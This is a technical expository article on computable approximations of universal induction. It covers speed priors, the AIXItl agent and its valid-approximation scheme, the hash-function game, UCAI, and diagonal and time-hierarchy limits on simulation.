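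Running *k* phases takes about *k* · 2^(*k*+1) steps. The number of phases depends on how improbable the data are, since the missing part must be small compared with the total. Take a string of 10 bits with no pattern, and suppose that an error of 10% is acceptable. If we ignore the machine's overhead, the string's probability is about 2^-20 under *S_Fast*, and 24 phases are enough, or fewer than a billion steps. Under *S_Kt* the probability is about 2^-10, but the method needs some 20,000 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits. Filan and colleagues give these general limits for a string of *n* bits:

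| Data | Time to compute *S_Fast* | Time to compute *S_Kt* |
|---|---|---|
| Any string | exponential in *n* | doubly exponential in *n* |
| A sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial in *n* | exponential in a power of *n* |

Better algorithms might reduce these times, but no algorithm can approximate either prior well in polynomial time for every string. If one could, Putnam's diagonal argument would give a sequence that can be computed in polynomial time but on which the predictor is wrong every time. That would be a contradiction, because the predictor should make only about log *n* errors on such a sequence. A speed prior can learn every polynomial-time sequence only because it is not computable in polynomial time.

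Limiting program length or running time in advance can save time. Filan and colleagues discuss a predictor, described by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time but works only for sources within limits the user has to set on both. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) similarly uses a speed prior over programs of one fixed length, because running every program for every amount of time is impractical. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes an approximation that competes with every short and fast predictor, with an overhead exponential in that predictor's length.

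Calculating the probabilities may also be unnecessary, since the learning method in *Learning with Simulators* needs only approximate samples from a time-bounded version of the universal mixture. The coin-tossing procedure makes sampling easy when there is no data, but a predictor needs samples that agree with everything it has seen, and these may be extremely rare. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, earlier procedures for drawing such samples take time exponential in the data's computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits a description of the data needs if it must also run fast.

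### The weight of a program as slow as the predictor

Consider a predictor that computes *S_Fast* by running *k* phases of FAST, and stops once the missing part is at most a fraction ε of the total. How much weight does it give to a program that takes as many steps as the predictor itself? Such a program cannot finish within the first *k* phases, so its entire weight lies in the missing part. From the formulas above, a program of *L* bits that fits the data has a share of at most

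$$\frac{\varepsilon \cdot 2^{-2L}}{k-1}$$

With an error of 1%, 50 phases and a program of 100 bits, this share is about 10^-64. The predictor ignores it, and would do so even if the program were a copy of the predictor.

*S_Kt* also limits the combined probability of all strings that no program can print within *t* steps, which Filan and colleagues show is at most 1/*t*. Every program that prints one of these strings takes more than *t* steps, so its weight is less than 2^(-*L*)/*t*, and the terms 2^(-*L*) add up to at most 1. After 10^18 steps of work, a predictor should therefore be nearly certain that some program could have printed the data in less time.

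If the fast programs did no better than chance, a slow program with a prior probability of 10^-18 could catch up with them in posterior probability by predicting about 60 bits of data without error. But a predictor that relies on simulation has to run the slow program to find out that it fits the data.

### Does the world favour fast programs?

Schmidhuber argues that slow programs are less likely to explain our observations because whatever computes the world probably has limited resources. An agent's own shortage of computing time is a good reason not to run a slow program, but it isn't obviously a reason to think the program is wrong. He assumes that a deterministic program generates everything we observe, and imagines a "Great Programmer" who wants to compute all possible universes. FAST would be the natural choice because it computes each universe as fast as the best program for it,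 apart from a constant factor. Each later phase of FAST takes more computation, so the programmer is less likely to reach it. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he compares this to the data on your computer, most of which took a few microseconds to compute, while a few files took hours and very few took days.

Schmidhuber derives some bold predictions from this. The probability that the universe will last 2^*n* times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(-*n*). Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, are really the output of a short, fast pseudo-random generator. Large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would require too much computation.

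In December 2000, Wei Dai objected on an internet mailing list that the prediction about randomness results from counting length twice. Schmidhuber replied that other priors also give a vanishing probability to truly random universes, and that his prior adds only the requirement that the generator be fast. Dai (2000) answered that although each random universe is improbable, there are a great many of them, and under the other priors the two effects cancel out. With 100 random bits, for example, there are 2^100 possible universes. The universal mixture divides the weight of each by 2^100, so their total weight stays the same. The speed prior divides each weight by 2^200, so the total falls by a factor of 2^100, while a pseudo-random generator is penalised for its length only once. Dai thought that each new bit should halve the weight, since otherwise one could in theory compute the history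 of the universe from a single tea leaf. *S_Kt* does halve the weight for each new bit, so it avoids the problem.

The prediction about quantum computers depends on the choice of universal machine. The best known general methods for simulating *m* interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer need a number of steps that grows exponentially with *m*, while a quantum computer would need far fewer. Changing the machine shifts program lengths by a fixed number of bits, but it can change running times without limit. When a correspondent raised this on the same mailing list, Schmidhuber (2000) answered that there was no evidence that explaining the world requires anything more powerful than an ordinary Turing machine. Hal Finney (2002) suggested testing the prediction by building a small quantum computer, and small ones do work. In his lecture, Schmidhuber accepts that machines for simulating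 quantum systems may do well, but still expects general-purpose ones that could break codes to fail. The evidence so far goes against him, though his prediction concerns larger machines than Finney's test would need.

A commenter on *Efficient Induction*, a post about priors for efficient hypotheses, calls the speed prior "flat-out falsified" by the enormous amount of computation physics requires. That goes too far if the amount is merely large. A universe that takes 10^120 steps to compute loses about 400 bits of weight, or 50 characters of text, which a good theory could easily make up for by explaining more data. The objection is much stronger for quantum physics on a classical computer, where the penalty can grow by a fixed amount with every particle. The post suggests penalising the logarithm of the running time, as *S_Kt* does, but using quantum circuits to measure the computation.

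A predictor that trusts the speed prior also has little reason to keep looking for hidden patterns. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls the speed prior the most "conservative" of those it compares, because it implies that if a faster way to compress the data existed, someone would already have found it. This fits poorly with Schmidhuber's advice to search for the generator behind neutron decay, although he says hardly anyone has looked.

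*Efficient Induction* also considers a purely practical argument, that we might as well discard slow hypotheses because we cannot use them to make predictions. As the post points out, this would justify dropping every hypothesis that is too slow, but not a gradual penalty. The argument would also apply equally well if the true hypothesis were one of those dropped.

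## The AIXItl agent step by step

The speed priors lower the weight of slow programs gradually. A designer can also set hard limits and ignore every program longer than *l* bits or needing more than *t* steps per cycle. Hutter describes two agents with such limits, and later writers often confuse them. One mixes environment models within the limits. The other, AIXItl, compares policies within the limits and follows the one with the highest proven claim.

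### A bounded mixture of environment models

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula and shorten its list of hypotheses. The bounded version of the universal mixture is

$$\xi^{tl}(e_1 \ldots e_n \mid a_1 \ldots a_n) \;=\; \sum_{\rho \,:\, \ell(\rho) \le l,\; t(\rho) \le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\, \rho(e_1 \ldots e_n \mid a_1 \ldots a_n)$$

Each *e* is a percept, an observation together with its reward. Each ρ is a program that calculates the probability of the percepts given the actions *a*. The sum includes only programs that have at most *l* bits and finish within *t* steps. The agent then plans as AIXI does.

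This agent can learn to predict its environment if some program within the limits describes that environment well enough. Hutter thinks many problems qualify, such as classifying examples or minimising a function that is easy to compute. Games are harder because the environment includes an opponent who may take a lot of computation to simulate. He also mentions the chemistry of biological molecules.

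The trouble is the cost of planning. If there are *A* possible actions and *E* possible percepts, and the agent looks *h* cycles ahead, it faces (*A* · *E*)^*h* possible futures and has to evaluate up to 2^*l* programs on them. The time per cycle is therefore

$$O\big((A \cdot E)^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t\big)$$

An agent that already knew the true environment would still need about (*A* · *E*)^*h* · *t* steps to plan by brute force. So the bounded mixture takes about 2^*l* times as long as this agent and performs about as well.

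Hutter uses chess to show how little this achieves. Suppose each side has 30 legal moves in a typical position, and a program can examine a billion positions before it moves. It can look three moves ahead for each side by brute force, since 30^6 is 729 million. With *l* = 20, the bounded-mixture agent does a million times as much work to play at the same level, which is very poor. Good chess programs skip hopeless lines and judge positions without playing them out. But these tricks are part of the player, and a model of the environment contains only the board, the rules and the opponent.

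The agent also restarts its calculations in every cycle, and Hutter doubts that any practically interesting AI system works without reusing earlier results. The mixture is more reasonable for predicting a sequence of bits, because the predictor looks only one step ahead and planning adds only a small factor. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter account of the same theory, Hutter writes that time-limited mixtures suit sequence prediction but fail for AIXI. "Fail" is a strong word, since the agent is computable, but it does spend an enormous amount of time to match a bad opponent.

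### Policies that rate themselves

For AIXItl, Hutter changed the candidates to complete policies, which may use any method for choosing actions, including those of a good chess program. Each candidate also keeps its working memory from one cycle to the next, so with a time bound of a million steps per cycle, it can spread a billion-step calculation over 1,000 cycles.

Running every short program in the hope that one of them is intelligent is an old idea. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter compares it to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually writes Shakespeare or an AI program. The hard part is picking out the intelligent program. If a person picks it, they add their own intelligence to the system.

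Ideally, AIXItl would rank policies by their expected future reward under the universal mixture, but that value cannot be computed. Hutter therefore requires each candidate to output, in every cycle, an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

Each candidate also receives the actions that AIXItl took, because AIXItl may have followed other candidates in the past. A candidate may have recommended a different action at every past step and still be the best one to follow now.

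### Valid approximation

A candidate could win every time by claiming a huge reward. To prevent this, AIXItl admits only valid approximations, which are policies that never claim more than they would get. For a policy *p*, the condition is

$$w_k^p \;\le\; V_k^{p\xi} \quad \text{in every cycle } k \text{ and after every possible history}$$

Here *w* is the claim and *V* is the expected reward from cycle *k* onwards under the universal mixture ξ, assuming *p* chooses all remaining actions. The claim *w* may be lower than *V* but not higher.

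Take again the example of AIXI's last cycle, in which going left is worth 1/8 and going right is worth 3/32. (These are weighted sums. Dividing them by the total weight would not change their order.) Suppose there are four policies:

| Policy | Action | Value | Claim | Overclaims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | left | 1/8 | 1/8 | no |
| Q | right | 3/32 | 3/32 | no |
| R | right | 3/32 | 1/2 | yes |
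| S | left | 1/8 | 0 | no |

AIXItl excludes R and follows P. If P were not on the list, AIXItl would follow Q and go right. S recommends the better action, but AIXItl would not follow it because S's claim is lower than Q's.

AIXItl assumes that rewards are never negative, so leaving an environment out of the sum can only lower the total. This makes safe claims easy to construct. A candidate can run some environment programs for a while, add up the weighted rewards from those that reproduce the history, and claim the result. With more time, it finds more environments and its claim rises. Hutter uses this to show that provably valid policies can make claims arbitrarily close to AIXI's value. A candidate can instead try to prove its claim afresh in every cycle and claim 0 whenever it fails.

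A candidate can base its claim on a proof instead of a simulation. If an environment flips a bit 2^1000 times before it gives a reward, a candidate that can prove the outcome may include this environment in its claim. Hutter notes that candidates can use proofs to justify high claims without running the short, slow programs that contribute most of the expected reward. In AIXItl, the bounds *l* and *t* therefore apply only to policies, and the environments that determine a policy's value can have any length and running time.

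Many descriptions wrongly treat *l* and *t* as limits on the environment models. They include *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019), *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022), and others that describe AIXItl as AIXI with a shorter list of hypotheses. Rathi gives the computation time as *t* · 2^*l*, which is correct for AIXItl, but the agent he describes is the bounded mixture, which also needs time for planning.

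### The nine steps

AIXItl does the first four steps once, before its first action:

1. Write out every string of *l_P* bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which it is.
2. Discard every program longer than *l* bits.
3. Give each remaining program a time-out. If it has not produced an action and a claim after *t* steps, stop it, set its claim to 0 and fill in an arbitrary action.
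4. Set the cycle counter to 1.

It then repeats the other five in every cycle:

5. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far. Each continues from its own earlier work and reads only what is new.
6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Carry out that program's action.
8. Receive an observation and a reward from the environment.
9. Add 1 to the counter and go back to step 5.

Only step 1 involves reasoning about what the programs do. After that, AIXItl just runs programs and compares numbers. The time-out cannot make a valid policy invalid, because a claim of 0 is never too high. A program that runs out of time in one cycle can still be selected in a later one.

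In the bounded mixture, many models with small weights can together outweigh one model with a large weight. In AIXItl, by contrast, a single candidate determines each action, although its claim already averages over many environments.

### The optimality theorem and its costs

Let *p* be any policy that rates itself, has at most *l* bits, needs at most *t* steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity of at most *l_P* bits. By the theorem, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of *p* in every cycle and after every history. Hutter expresses this by calling AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than *p*. The theorem holds because *p* is one of the candidates, and AIXItl always selects the one with the highest claim.

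The theorem also gives three figures for the agent's size and speed. The last column works them out for *l* = 20, *t* = 1 million and *l_P* = 1,000, taking all unknown constant factors to be 1:

| | General figure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | O(log(*l* · *t* · *l_P*)) | about 35 bits, plus a fixed part |
| Set-up time | O(*l_P*² · 2^(*l_P*)) | about 10^307 steps |
| Time per cycle | O(2^*l* · *t*) | about 10^12 steps |

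The program is short because it doesn't store the candidates. The fixed part contains a universal machine, a proof checker and the loop above, and the rest encodes three numbers. Raising *l* from 20 to a million adds about 16 bits. For large bounds, AIXItl is therefore much shorter than many of the policies it is compared with, but also far slower.

In each cycle, about a million programs run for up to a million steps each. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 17 minutes per action, and one that performs 10^18 would need about a microsecond. But a 20-bit program is only as long as two and a half characters of text, so an interesting policy is unlikely to fit. Each bit added to the program length limit doubles the computation time.

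The set-up takes much longer, because AIXItl first has to check all 2^(*l_P*) strings. (Hutter's first version, from 2000, had *l_P* in place of *l_P*², which makes little difference next to 2^1000.) A proof about a program has to include the program, so *l_P* must be larger than *l*, and Hutter expects it to be very much larger. The set-up would then take longer than all the cycles of any reasonable lifetime combined. Even with proofs of 100 bits, or about twelve characters, a machine running 10^18 steps a second would need about 400 million years for the set-up.

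AIXItl does nothing else during this time. Hutter's fastest algorithm for well-defined problems, which grew out of AIXItl, avoids the wait by searching for proofs while running the best program found so far. One could organise AIXItl the same way, starting with a few simple candidates and adding others as their proofs are found. Better theorem provers would also help. But Hutter thinks it will almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor 2^*l* without giving up universality.

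Practical approximations of AIXI don't use this algorithm. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe agents that learn with context tree weighting, which efficiently mixes a restricted class of predictors, and plan by sampling possible futures. These agents can run because they don't consider every program. Hutter reports that such an agent learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules.

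### Equal limits and Levin's shares

AIXItl allows every candidate *t* steps, whatever its length, while Levin search halves a program's share for each extra bit. Suppose both had a budget of 2^20 · 1,000,000 steps, or about 10^12. A program would then get the following number of steps:

| Length of the program | AIXItl with *l* = 20 | Levin's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 million | about 33 billion |
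| 10 bits | 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 million |
| 30 bits | none | about 1,000 |

With this budget, Levin's rule gives each candidate at least as much time as AIXItl does, and even gives a little to programs longer than *l*. This is possible because there are few short programs, so giving them more time adds little to the total. Equal limits are simpler, and they let Hutter state his theorem for all policies below a single time bound. But one could replace them with Levin's shares without increasing the order of the total computation time.

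A larger difference is that Levin search can stop at the first correct answer, because it checks each one. If a 5-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, the search takes about 32,000 steps. AIXItl cannot test whether a policy is the best available, because a program that has not finished may still make a higher claim. It has to run all the candidates in every cycle, even if the same 5-bit policy wins each time. Hutter mentions a Levin search through policies as another possible way to build a computable agent, similar to Schmidhuber's combination of OOPS with a world model.

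### Good policies that AIXItl passes over

The theorem covers only policies that also produce a justification for their actions. Hutter admits that some policies may find good actions quickly but need far too long to support them with a high claim. He doubts that good decisions above a certain level of complexity can be made without any justification, but concedes that turning this justification into a bound on expected reward may be impossible in reasonable time.

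Neural networks show why this problem may be serious. A network trained to play chess can choose strong moves quickly, and many also estimate their chance of winning. But these estimates come from training and are sometimes too high, so the network is not a valid approximation. To be admitted, it would need an additional part that lowers its estimates to provable values, which might be close to 0. AIXItl would then select a much weaker player with a slightly higher proven estimate.

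Other policies are valid but have no proof, or only a proof longer than *l_P*. AIXItl never runs these at all.

Another problem is that AIXItl can change policies halfway through a plan. Hutter again uses the example of chess, where it is usually hard to take over another player's game. A policy may also steer the environment into situations that only it can handle. Hutter expects changes of policy to work well between loosely connected episodes, such as separate games, but much less well within an episode.

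The same problem limits the theorem's guarantee, which is about claims and not directly about rewards. Suppose two cycles remain. Pressing A twice earns 10 at the end, while pressing A and then B earns 1. Policy P presses A both times. In the first cycle it correctly claims 10, but in the second it cannot establish a bound in time and claims 0. Policy Q presses B in the second cycle and correctly claims 1. If there are no other candidates, AIXItl follows P and then Q, and earns 1.

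P alone would have earned ten times as much as AIXItl, even though neither policy ever overclaimed and AIXItl always had the highest claim. AIXItl's own claim of 10 was too high because it was based on P staying in control. P could have avoided this by storing its first claim and repeating it. With large bounds, some candidate may do this, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

AIXItl also takes about 2^*l* times as long as the policies it competes with. Hutter wanted an agent that runs in time *t* and matches every policy that does the same, but he suspected that none exists.

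### The hash-function game

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, describes a game in which AIXItl may never learn an obvious rule. In each round the player sees a string *h* of 512 bits, presses 0 or 1, and then sees a string *s* of 256 bits. Pressing 1 earns a dollar and pressing 0 earns nothing. The strings have no effect on the reward, but *h* is always the SHA-512 hash of *s*. SHA-512 is a standard function that is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *h*. Trying every possible *s* would take up to 2^256 attempts.

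The post argues informally that AIXI would do well. The shortest models of the game contain the strings *s* and compute the hashes from them. AIXI has unlimited time, so it can find the one with the correct *s* for the current round. In that model the current round works like all the others, so AIXI expects 1 to be rewarded.

AIXItl needs a policy whose claim can be proved. Such a policy has to rely on models that store the current *h* as 512 arbitrary bits and treat the current round as an exception, with a hash used in every earlier round. The policy cannot find the model with the correct *s*, because that would require inverting the hash. It also cannot assume that *h* is a hash, because a valid approximation must not overclaim after any possible history, and in some histories the latest string is not the hash of any 256-bit string.

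A model that has an exception for the current round can also reverse the reward in that round, so that 0 is rewarded instead of 1. This model fits the past rounds just as well as one in which 1 is still rewarded, so only program length can favour one over the other. In the next round the new string becomes the exception and the same comparison decides again, so playing more rounds never helps.

The post says only that AIXItl "may" press 0, and offers no proof. Normally, a model that changes both the string and the reward should need more instructions than one that changes only the string. If it needs 5 more bits, pressing 1 supports a claim 32 times as high, so AIXItl presses 1. It goes wrong only if the universal machine happens to make the model that changes both shorter. Even if AIXItl chooses correctly, it does so because of its prior, with no help from its experience of the game.

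One commenter objects that the link between *h* and *s* doesn't affect the reward, so AIXItl should do no worse than in a game with random strings. But with random strings, a model has to store *h* as arbitrary bits in every round, so the current round is like the earlier ones and their rewards count as evidence. A reply to the comment makes the similar point that AIXItl treats being unable to prove that *h* is a hash as if it were a reliable sign that it isn't one.

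The bounded mixture does not have this problem for long. A model of at most *l* bits can store the string *s* for at most *l*/256 rounds. In all other rounds, past and present, a fast model has to treat *h* as noise until *s* appears. The current round therefore looks like most of the earlier ones, and the agent learns that 1 earns reward if *t* is large enough to process the history. The game therefore remains a problem for AIXItl, which relies on proven claims, but not for this cruder agent.

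Hutter discusses the related case of messages encrypted with RSA. The public key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the messages quickly. The rule for decrypting has a short description because the key determines the primes. AIXI therefore needs very little data to learn the rule, even though finding the primes takes an extremely long time. Hutter writes that no practical set-up time is long enough for AIXItl, but that in theory a long enough set-up would find the primes once and for all.

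This remedy works because there is only one key, so the policy can store its secret. Even so, the secret for a 2,048-bit key takes about 1,024 bits, and a length bound of 1,024 already multiplies the time per cycle by 2^1024. The hash game has a new secret in every round, and a table of all the answers would need 2^256 entries. A longer set-up would help only if it produced a fast way to invert the hash, which may not exist.

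Pure prediction has a similar difficulty. Garrabrant's *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) gives an example in which a predictor modelled on Solomonoff's method fails to converge to the correct probabilities for the output of a simple but slow program.

### UCAI: programs that always halt

Katayama proposes UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), an agent with no length bound. It is an alternative to the bounded mixture because its candidates are models of the environment and it uses no proofs about policies.

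AIXI's formula is uncomputable partly because some programs never finish. UCAI avoids this by using hypotheses written in a language in which every program halts. Examples include the typed lambda calculi, which are simple formal languages for defining functions. Their rules exclude loops and self-reference that could run forever. Any program with a fixed time-out can be rewritten in such a language, so UCAI keeps all of the bounded mixture's hypotheses.

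There are still infinitely many programs, but the agent rarely needs to consider them all. Their weights add up to a finite total, so after the first few million programs, the rest may have very little weight. Suppose the programs run so far are enough to place the value of going left between 0.40 and 0.41 and the value of going right between 0.30 and 0.31, whatever the others do. The agent can then go left without running the remaining programs.

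Katayama makes this precise by calculating each value digit by digit, starting with the most significant. Ordinary digits don't always allow this. When adding 0.333... and 0.666..., for example, no number of digits is enough to tell whether the sum should begin with 0.9 or 1.0. He therefore uses binary numbers with the digits -1, 0 and 1, so that later negative digits can correct an early digit that is slightly too high. He uses this method to prove that UCAI can calculate the value of every action to any desired precision.

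That isn't always enough to choose an action. If two actions have the same value, calculating more digits never settles the comparison, and the agent runs forever. To avoid this, Katayama lowers the prior weight of each program by a random amount of at most one part in 2^64. If rewards are restricted to positive numbers, exact ties then have probability 0, so the agent reaches a decision with probability 1. This requires an ideal source of random bits.

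UCAI still has no limit on its running time. A program that counts to 2^1000 before it answers halts eventually, but no computer will ever finish running it. If the program is short, it has a large weight, and the agent may need its answer to determine even the first digits. The agent also has to plan through all possible futures, as with the bounded mixture. Rathi concludes that the computation time remains impractical.

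Katayama suggests that the agent could stop at a deadline and choose at random among the actions still tied for best. He expects this to work better than a separate time-out for each program, because UCAI can skip the long programs when the short ones already determine the best action. But he proves no time bound, and separate time-outs prevent one slow program from using up the others' time. His title is therefore too strong if "AIXItl" means the agent that compares policies. UCAI considers more environments than the bounded mixture, but AIXItl's policies are already evaluated against the full universal mixture, and AIXItl has a proven limit on its time per cycle.

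Even without the length bound, UCAI's hypotheses don't include every computable environment. A diagonal argument shows that a language in which every program halts cannot contain an interpreter for itself. Otherwise, one could write a program that runs the interpreter on its own code and returns a different answer. Katayama replies that an environment only has to finish its work for one cycle at a time. It can still contain a general-purpose computer, with a memory that lasts from cycle to cycle and a processor that performs a limited number of steps in each. UCAI's hypotheses can therefore include a world with ordinary computers, but not one that answers every action by running an arbitrary program of UCAI's language to the end.

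## Why a simulator needs more time than what it simulates

With *l* = 20 and *t* = 1 million, AIXItl takes about 10^12 steps per cycle, while each of its candidates gets at most a million. A program as slow as AIXItl would therefore get only a millionth of the time it needs. Raising *t* to 10^12 doesn't help, because AIXItl would then take about 10^18 steps per cycle.

Two arguments show that a bounded agent must have a gap like this somewhere. The accounting argument adds up the steps an agent spends on running programs, so it applies only to simulation. The diagonal argument applies to every method of prediction, including proof and learned regularities, but it shows only that each predictor is wrong about some program, which can be about as long and as slow as the predictor.

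### The accounting argument

An agent that runs *N* programs for *t* steps each takes at least *N* · *t* steps. If *N* is 2 or more, the agent takes at least twice as long as any program it runs to the end. If it instead divides time by Levin's method, it takes about 2^*L* times as many steps as any *L*-bit program it runs to the end.

Parallel hardware reduces the time AIXItl takes, but not the total number of steps it computes. With a million processors, AIXItl could finish a cycle in about the time one candidate takes. But a copy of AIXItl would also need a million processors to keep up, and each candidate runs on only one.

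An agent with a single candidate would avoid the factor *N*, but it would still have to interpret the candidate's instructions. How long this takes depends on the machine. A Turing machine has a finite-state control unit and one or more tapes, and it can move only one square per step on each tape. A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes but must be able to imitate machines with any number.

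*On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) simulates a machine with several tapes by putting their contents on a single tape and sweeping across it for every simulated step. After *T* steps the written part may be about *T* squares long, so the simulation takes on the order of *T*² steps. *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (Hennie and Stearns, 1966) reduced this to *T* log *T*. Its simulator keeps the symbols it needs next in one fixed place and brings other symbols there as required. It divides the rest of the tape into areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more squares, with spare room in each, so that most moves disturb only the smallest areas. An area twice as large takes twice as long to rearrange but needs it half as often, so each area takes about the same total time, on the order of *T* steps, and the simulation uses about log *T* areas.

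Ordinary computers can jump to any place in memory, which makes simulation even faster. The textbook chapter *Modeling running time* describes a universal program for such a machine that takes a constant number of steps per simulated step. The constant depends on the simulated program, but not on its input or running time.

Better hardware can make up for a simulator's fixed slowdown factor. For example, a modern laptop can imitate a 1980s games console faster than the console itself ran. Hartmanis and Stearns prove a general version of this for Turing machines. By packing several tape symbols into one larger symbol, a machine can do the work of several steps in one, so some machine prints the same sequence twice as fast, or a thousand times as fast. The accounting argument therefore compares numbers of steps on the same machine, and doesn't rule out a simulator that runs faster in real time.

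A simulator can also save memory. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) shows that a computation of *t* steps on a multitape machine never needs more than about √(*t* log *t*) squares of tape. If the bound's unknown constant factor is taken to be 1, a computation of a trillion steps fits into about 6 million squares. A simulator can therefore simulate a program that uses far more memory than the simulator has, but this doesn't save any time.

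### A program that runs itself

Suppose a program computes its answer by running a copy of itself to the end. The copy does the same, so it starts another copy, and so on. If the program finished after *T* steps, running the copy would have taken at least *T* steps, and printing the result would have taken at least one more. *T* would then have to be at least *T* + 1, which is impossible, so the program never finishes.

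*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* describes what happens when a universal machine receives its own description. The description reproduces itself repeatedly on the tape, each time in a more indirect form. Each level also runs more slowly than the one above. If the machine needs ten steps to simulate one, the first copy runs at a tenth of full speed and the second at a hundredth. After a trillion steps, the program is at most about twelve copies deep.

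A computer that tries to simulate the whole universe has the same problem, because the universe contains the computer. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) concludes that an exact simulation is impossible. The conclusion depends on the simulation being exact, because a computer that models itself only roughly can avoid the regress.

A time limit stops the regress but changes what the program computes. Suppose each copy gets half as much time as the program that started it, and outputs its best guess when the time is up. The original program then computes what it would do with half the time. For a chess program, this may often be the same move it would make with the full time, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

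### The diagonal argument

Some programs have shortcuts, so an agent might hope to predict what it cannot afford to run. Let *P* be any program that reads the text of another program and predicts whether it will print 0 or 1. *P* may use simulation, proofs, a neural network or anything else. Now write a program *D* that does three things:

1. It writes out its own text.
2. It runs *P* on that text.
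3. It prints 1 if *P* answers 0, and 0 if *P* answers 1.

Whatever *P* answers about *D* is wrong. If *P* never answers, it has made no prediction.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem from 1938 shows that the first instruction is possible, even though a program can't contain its own text as a quotation without being longer than itself. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem, for every computable way of transforming programs there is a program that behaves like its own transformed version. Here the transformation takes a text *x* and produces the program "run *P* on *x* and print the opposite". The theorem therefore provides a text *D* that behaves like "run *P* on *D* and print the opposite".

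*D* consists of *P* and a fixed number of extra bits for copying its text and reversing the answer. Its running time is the time *P* takes to answer, plus a little for the copying:

$$\ell(D) \le \ell(P) + c, \qquad \mathrm{time}(D) \le \mathrm{time}_P(D) + c' \cdot \ell(D)$$

Here ℓ is length in bits, time_*P*(*D*) is the number of steps *P* needs to make its prediction about *D*, and *c* and *c'* don't depend on *P*. Suppose *P* has 10 million bits and answers within a billion steps. If *c* is 10,000 and *c'* is 10, *D* has 10.01 million bits and takes about 1.1 billion steps, so it is only 0.1% longer than *P* and about 10% slower.

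These formulas also limit what a predictor can achieve within the bounds *l* and *t*. Suppose *P* is right about every program that has at most *l* bits and finishes within *t* steps. *D* must then have more than *l* bits or take more than *t* steps. *P* must therefore have nearly *l* bits or more, or take nearly *t* steps or more.

A predictor can meet this condition by being slow or by being long. A short, slow predictor runs each program, which takes *t* steps multiplied by the overhead of simulation. A long predictor can be fast if it contains a table of all the answers. For *l* = 20, the table has to cover about 2 million programs, which takes about 2 million bits at one bit each. Looking up an answer is quick, even for programs that run for a trillion steps. The contrary program for this predictor has to contain the table, so it is far longer than 20 bits. But somebody has to fill in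 the table first, and without shortcuts that means running all 2 million programs.

Hilary Putnam's argument against universal predictors has the same structure, except that the predictor is given only the bits printed so far. The contrary program therefore doesn't need its own text, and it takes about as long per bit as the predictor. If the predictor needs *n*² steps for the *n*th bit, the contrary program needs about *n*³/3 steps for the first *n* bits, or about 333 million for the first thousand.

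### Combining predictors

One response is to combine many predictors, so that one succeeds where another fails. This can work extremely well, but the combination takes more computation than its members. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) studies predictors written as primitive recursive programs. These are, roughly, programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. They always halt, although they may take an enormous number of steps.

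Leshem's combined predictor starts with one of these programs and adds another after predictions 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, so after a million predictions it uses about 1,400 of them. It gives more weight to programs that have made fewer errors. In the long run, its error rate on any sequence is no worse than that of any of the programs. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run. The combined predictor's error rate on this sequence falls to zero, provided it adds the programs in a suitable order.

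The combined predictor is not primitive recursive. If it were, a primitive recursive program could run it and print the opposite of each prediction, and some primitive recursive predictor would predict that sequence perfectly. The combined predictor would then fail to match one of its own members. Sterkenburg describes the same effect for the class of all computable predictors, whose combination is not computable. In an agent with a time bound, the combination is computable but takes longer than the bound allows its members.

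### The time hierarchy theorem

The diagonal argument constructs a separate program for each predictor to get wrong, and another predictor may easily predict that program correctly. Hartmanis and Stearns construct a single sequence that no machine can print within a given time bound. Let *T*(*n*) be the number of steps allowed for printing the first *n* digits, and let *U*(*n*) be a larger allowance. If *U* grows faster than *T*², and both are reasonable functions such as *n*² or 2^*n*, then some sequence can be printed within *U* but not within *T*. This was the first version of the time hierarchy theorem.

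The proof describes a machine that goes through a list of all machines that work within *T*. It simulates the first one and prints zeros in the meantime. Because *U* grows faster than the time the simulation takes, the simulation eventually reaches the digit that the simulating machine has to print next. The simulating machine prints the opposite of that digit and moves on to the second machine on the list. Its output therefore differs from that of every machine on the list in at least one digit.

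The gap between *T* and *U* comes from the overhead of simulation, so cheaper simulation gives a sharper theorem. The last column takes unknown constants to be 1:

| Simulator | Steps to simulate *T* steps | Time that provably allows something new | Steps for *T* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine with one tape | on the order of *T*² | anything that grows faster than *T*² | 10^12 |
| Turing machine with two tapes | on the order of *T* log *T* | anything that grows faster than *T* log *T* | 2 × 10^7 |
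| Machine that can jump to any place in memory | a fixed multiple of *T* | *T* times any factor that grows without limit | 10^6 |

The theorem adds to the diagonal argument by showing that no fixed speed-up removes the limit, because every machine still fails on the sequence if we multiply the time allowance *T* by a thousand. It also shows that the only obstacle is a lack of time, since a machine whose allowance grows somewhat faster than *T* can do the task.

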